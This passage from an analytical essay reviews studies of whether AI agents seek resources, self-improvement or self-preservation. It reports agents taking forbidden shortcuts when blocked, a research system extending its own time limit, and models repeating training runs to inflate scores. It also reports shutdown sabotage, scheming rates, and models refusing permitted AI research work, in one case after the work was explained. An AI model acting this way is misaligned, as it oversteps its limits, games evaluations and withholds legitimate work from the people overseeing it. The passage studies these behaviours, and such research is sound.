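| Shortcut allowed but useless | 1 | 0.5% |
| Shortcut forbidden, approved procedure blocked | 37 | 17.6% |

The cleanest comparison is between the two versions that allowed the shortcut, which differed only in whether it would help with the task. Agents used the shortcut 17 times when it would help and once when it would not. We should expect this pattern from an agent that chooses means for their usefulness, but also from one that training has rewarded for completing tasks, since useless shortcuts would never have earned it a reward.

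The comparison is evidence against imitation as the main explanation. If agents were acting out stories about machines that fight for survival, telling them that their existence was at stake should have made a difference, but the researchers detected none. Literal or careless reading of instructions explains some cases, because agents took 14 shortcuts when the rule was vague and 4 when it was clear. But it does not easily explain the 37 cases in the last version, where the rule was clear and the approved procedure did not work.

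Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reviewed the 86 cases and judged that 83 were shortcuts towards completing the task. In 74 of those, the agent had tried the approved procedure first, and in 69 it had opened the relevant policy or another document that set out the limits. The typical agent was therefore stuck and took the shortcut to finish the task. They found no evidence of coherent planning against users' wishes.

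Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro each took the shortcut in about 17 per cent of runs, and together they accounted for two thirds of all cases. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. When GPT-5.5 found the approved procedure blocked in the budget task, it reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. If taking the shortcut reflected a general tendency of intelligent agents, it should not vary this much between models of roughly similar ability. Differences in training are a more likely cause, though they may have affected how much the models respected the rules rather than how useful they judged the shortcut to be.

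In a small follow-up with the two Gemini models, the researchers repeated the blocked version of the three tasks that had produced the most cases. The agents took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Reminding them of the policy reduced the number to 4, and so did giving them an approved way to report that they were stuck. The second result supports the view that the agents took the shortcut as a way to finish, since reporting the problem gave them another.

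### How close this comes to cognitive enhancement

Very few of these cases involve an agent trying to think better. The tasks about the budget, the maintenance pause and the virtual machine accounted for 73 of the 86 cases. The other four tasks, including those about the more powerful account and the hidden notes, produced 13 cases in 960 runs, or about 1.4 per cent. The more powerful account would not have made the agent more intelligent, since the computing power was for a job the user wanted done. Only the hidden notes would have improved the agent's own later decisions.

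The theory doesn't predict much self-improvement in these tests. Most of the tasks were short, and an agent that cares only about its current task has little use for a lasting improvement, as in the model with a 5-day deadline. The tests give more support to the milder claim that agents will value information. Where the approved procedure was available, the agents used it to complete the task in 1,407 of 1,470 runs. They had to find out what the procedure was from documents and tools, and they did so without needing to be told to look before acting. This is the most modest kind of cognitive enhancement, and agents do it so routinely that researchers hardly ever count it as a finding.

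In 2024 the company Sakana AI reported that when its automated research system's experiments ran over a time limit, the system tried to extend the limit instead of making its code faster. This could reflect a lasting goal of getting more time, but the system had learned from code written by human programmers, many of whom would do the same to get rid of an error message. The extra time would also have served only the experiment the system was already running.

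In Epoch AI's test, both models also repeated nearly identical training runs, which makes a useless method more likely to look good by chance. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the trained model that happened to score well. Transcripts show that both models recognised that this would inflate their scores. Owen and Bye think it was probably reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score without doing what the score is supposed to measure, though they do not rule out confusion.

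These repeats could do much to help a model get a good score, but they would have taught it almost nothing about how to find a better training method. They therefore fit a history of rewards for good scores better than they fit a desire for improvement. When agents use extra computing power, we cannot assume they are trying to become more capable, even if their task is to make AI more capable.

Earlier reports of self-preservation are another reason for caution. Some studies found that models often sabotaged a shutdown mechanism while solving simple maths problems. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues cite a later analysis that attributed much of this to ambiguous instructions. They also cite a study that found low rates of scheming in realistic conditions, and much higher rates when the prompt encouraged the model to act as an independent agent.

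### Refusing to work on AI models

If AI systems feared that improvement would change their goals, as Salib predicted, they might decline to help with it. The study by the UK AI Security Institute comes closest to testing this. Souly and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and the preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 in simulated conversations where the model worked as a research assistant inside a leading AI company.

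They varied the purpose of the research tasks. Some aimed to change how a model behaves, for example by making it less inclined to preserve itself, making it less willing to report suspected wrongdoing, or changing its views on some issue. Others aimed at ordinary improvements, such as better performance in mathematics or fewer errors when using tools. They also varied whether the model to be changed was the one doing the research or a separate experimental model.

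The researchers looked mainly for sabotage and found none. But Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus 4.5 preview often refused to help, and they refused much more often when the work was meant to change a model's behaviour than when it was meant to make the model more capable. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 refused far less often.

The models' refusals only partly fit goal preservation. A realistic agent, in the sense of Everitt and colleagues, would resist changes to its values and welcome most improvements to its abilities, but it should also care a great deal about whose values would change. Overall, the models in the experiment refused about as often when the work was on another model as when it was on themselves.

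Souly and colleagues acknowledge that the other model might have been a replacement for the one doing the work, which would then have had a reason to care about the other model's values too. That possibility does not explain two refusals in the institute's own work. In one, Sonnet 4.5 declined to help format some descriptions of test scenarios, saying that it did not want to assist with research involving deception or harmful capabilities. In the other, it declined to edit transcripts so that models would mistake a test for real use. It agreed after a researcher explained in writing why the work was important, but the Opus 4.5 preview still refused.

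Neither job would have changed the values of the model that refused it. General caution about research that sounds harmful or deceptive explains these refusals and most of the others in the experiment. When the Opus 4.5 preview reasoned before answering, it refused slightly less often and sometimes concluded that it had been overthinking the implications and should just do the work. An agent protecting its goals ought to become more careful when it thinks about the consequences.

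Salib's argument also implies that an AI that feared more capable systems should refuse both to improve a model's mathematics and to change its values, but the models were much more willing to help with mathematics. Perhaps they thought that a small improvement in mathematics would not change a model's goals, in which case Salib would agree that they had little to fear.

The Opus 4.5 preview mentioned the possibility of a test in 12.7 per cent of cases without reasoning and 17.1 per cent with it, and Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5 and 36.3 per cent respectively. A model that suspects a test may refuse because it thinks the testers want it to. This problem affects nearly all the evidence on motives, since a model can suspect a test without mentioning it.

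### Telling the explanations apart

An experiment could separate the explanations by varying how much an improvement is worth to an agent while keeping everything else the same. Suppose an agent has to answer a series of questions, and can first spend 10 minutes installing a better search tool that will save it one minute per question. The user wants all the answers as soon as possible and doesn't mind whether the agent uses the tool. With 5 questions, installing it would delay the answers by 5 minutes. With 100 questions, it would save 90 minutes.

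| Change to the experiment | What an agent reasoning from ends to means would do | What would suggest another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Increase the number of questions from 5 to 100 | Start installing the tool at around 10 questions | The number makes no difference |
| Say more clearly that the tool is optional | Choose as before | It stops installing the tool, which suggests it had misread the instructions |
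| Add a story about an AI that outgrows its makers | Choose as before | It installs the tool more often, which suggests imitation |
| Say that a few rough answers in five minutes are worth more than all of them later | Skip the tool | It installs the tool and answers everything, which suggests a habit of finishing tasks |

Reward during training is the hardest explanation to separate from means-ends reasoning, because rewarding an agent on thousands of different tasks may teach it to work out which means will serve an end. It is therefore useful to test the agent on a kind of task unlike any it trained on. If it still installed the tool at the right point, it would be doing more than repeating what had earned it rewards.

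The experiment could also show whose goals the improvement serves. If the agent can install the tool only after answering the last question, and nobody has mentioned further work, an agent that cares only about its assignment has no reason to install it, but one with lasting goals of its own might. Installing the tool would then be much better evidence for the pursuit claim than any shortcut taken to finish a task.

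*An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* draws a related distinction between instrumental behaviour that a system needs to reach the end its developers and users gave it, and behaviour that arises when training, prompts and surroundings combine in ways nobody planned. The 37 shortcuts taken when the approved procedure was blocked look like the first kind, because in those runs the shortcut was the only way to complete the task. The refusals to format text look like the second. Neither kind requires the system to have goals beyond those it was given.

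### What developers ask of their models

Omohundro allowed that explicit countermeasures could suppress the drives he described, and developers do try to suppress them. Since 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave, has barred them from pursuing "model-enhancing aims" of their own, such as accumulating computing power or data. The models may still use such resources when their instructions call for it.

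Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and uses it in training. Under the constitution, Claude should generally give priority to safety when aims conflict, because its values may be flawed. Safety here means not undermining appropriate human oversight. Claude should not seek power in unauthorised ways, or influence the training of AI systems, including itself, in ways that the people responsible for it have forbidden or would forbid if asked. It may help to develop other models, but it should follow its instructions in doing so and not try to preserve its own traits in them.

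These rules leave decisions about the larger steps in cognitive enhancement to humans. They do not forbid smaller ones, such as reading a document before acting or thinking for longer about a hard problem, which developers train models to do. The remark by Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus 4.5 preview that humans should approve any work on the models' own training is consistent with this policy. Both models predate the constitution, so it did not cause the remark, though earlier training may have taught them something similar.

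The rules make the evidence harder to interpret. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 may have taken no shortcuts because they had no tendency to do so, or because training had suppressed that tendency. The number of runs is also fairly small. Even if we treat the runs as independent, a model that took the shortcut nearly 2 per cent of the time would have about a one in twenty chance of never taking it in 168 runs.

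Studying only finished models can't show which explanation is right. A more direct test would reward two copies of the same model for completing long and varied tasks, but train only one of them to follow rules about acquiring resources and abilities. If Omohundro's claim is right, the copy without that training should come to seek improvements that nobody asked for, and do so more as its tasks get longer. If it never did, even when an improvement would plainly have helped, that would be strong evidence against his claim for systems of this kind.
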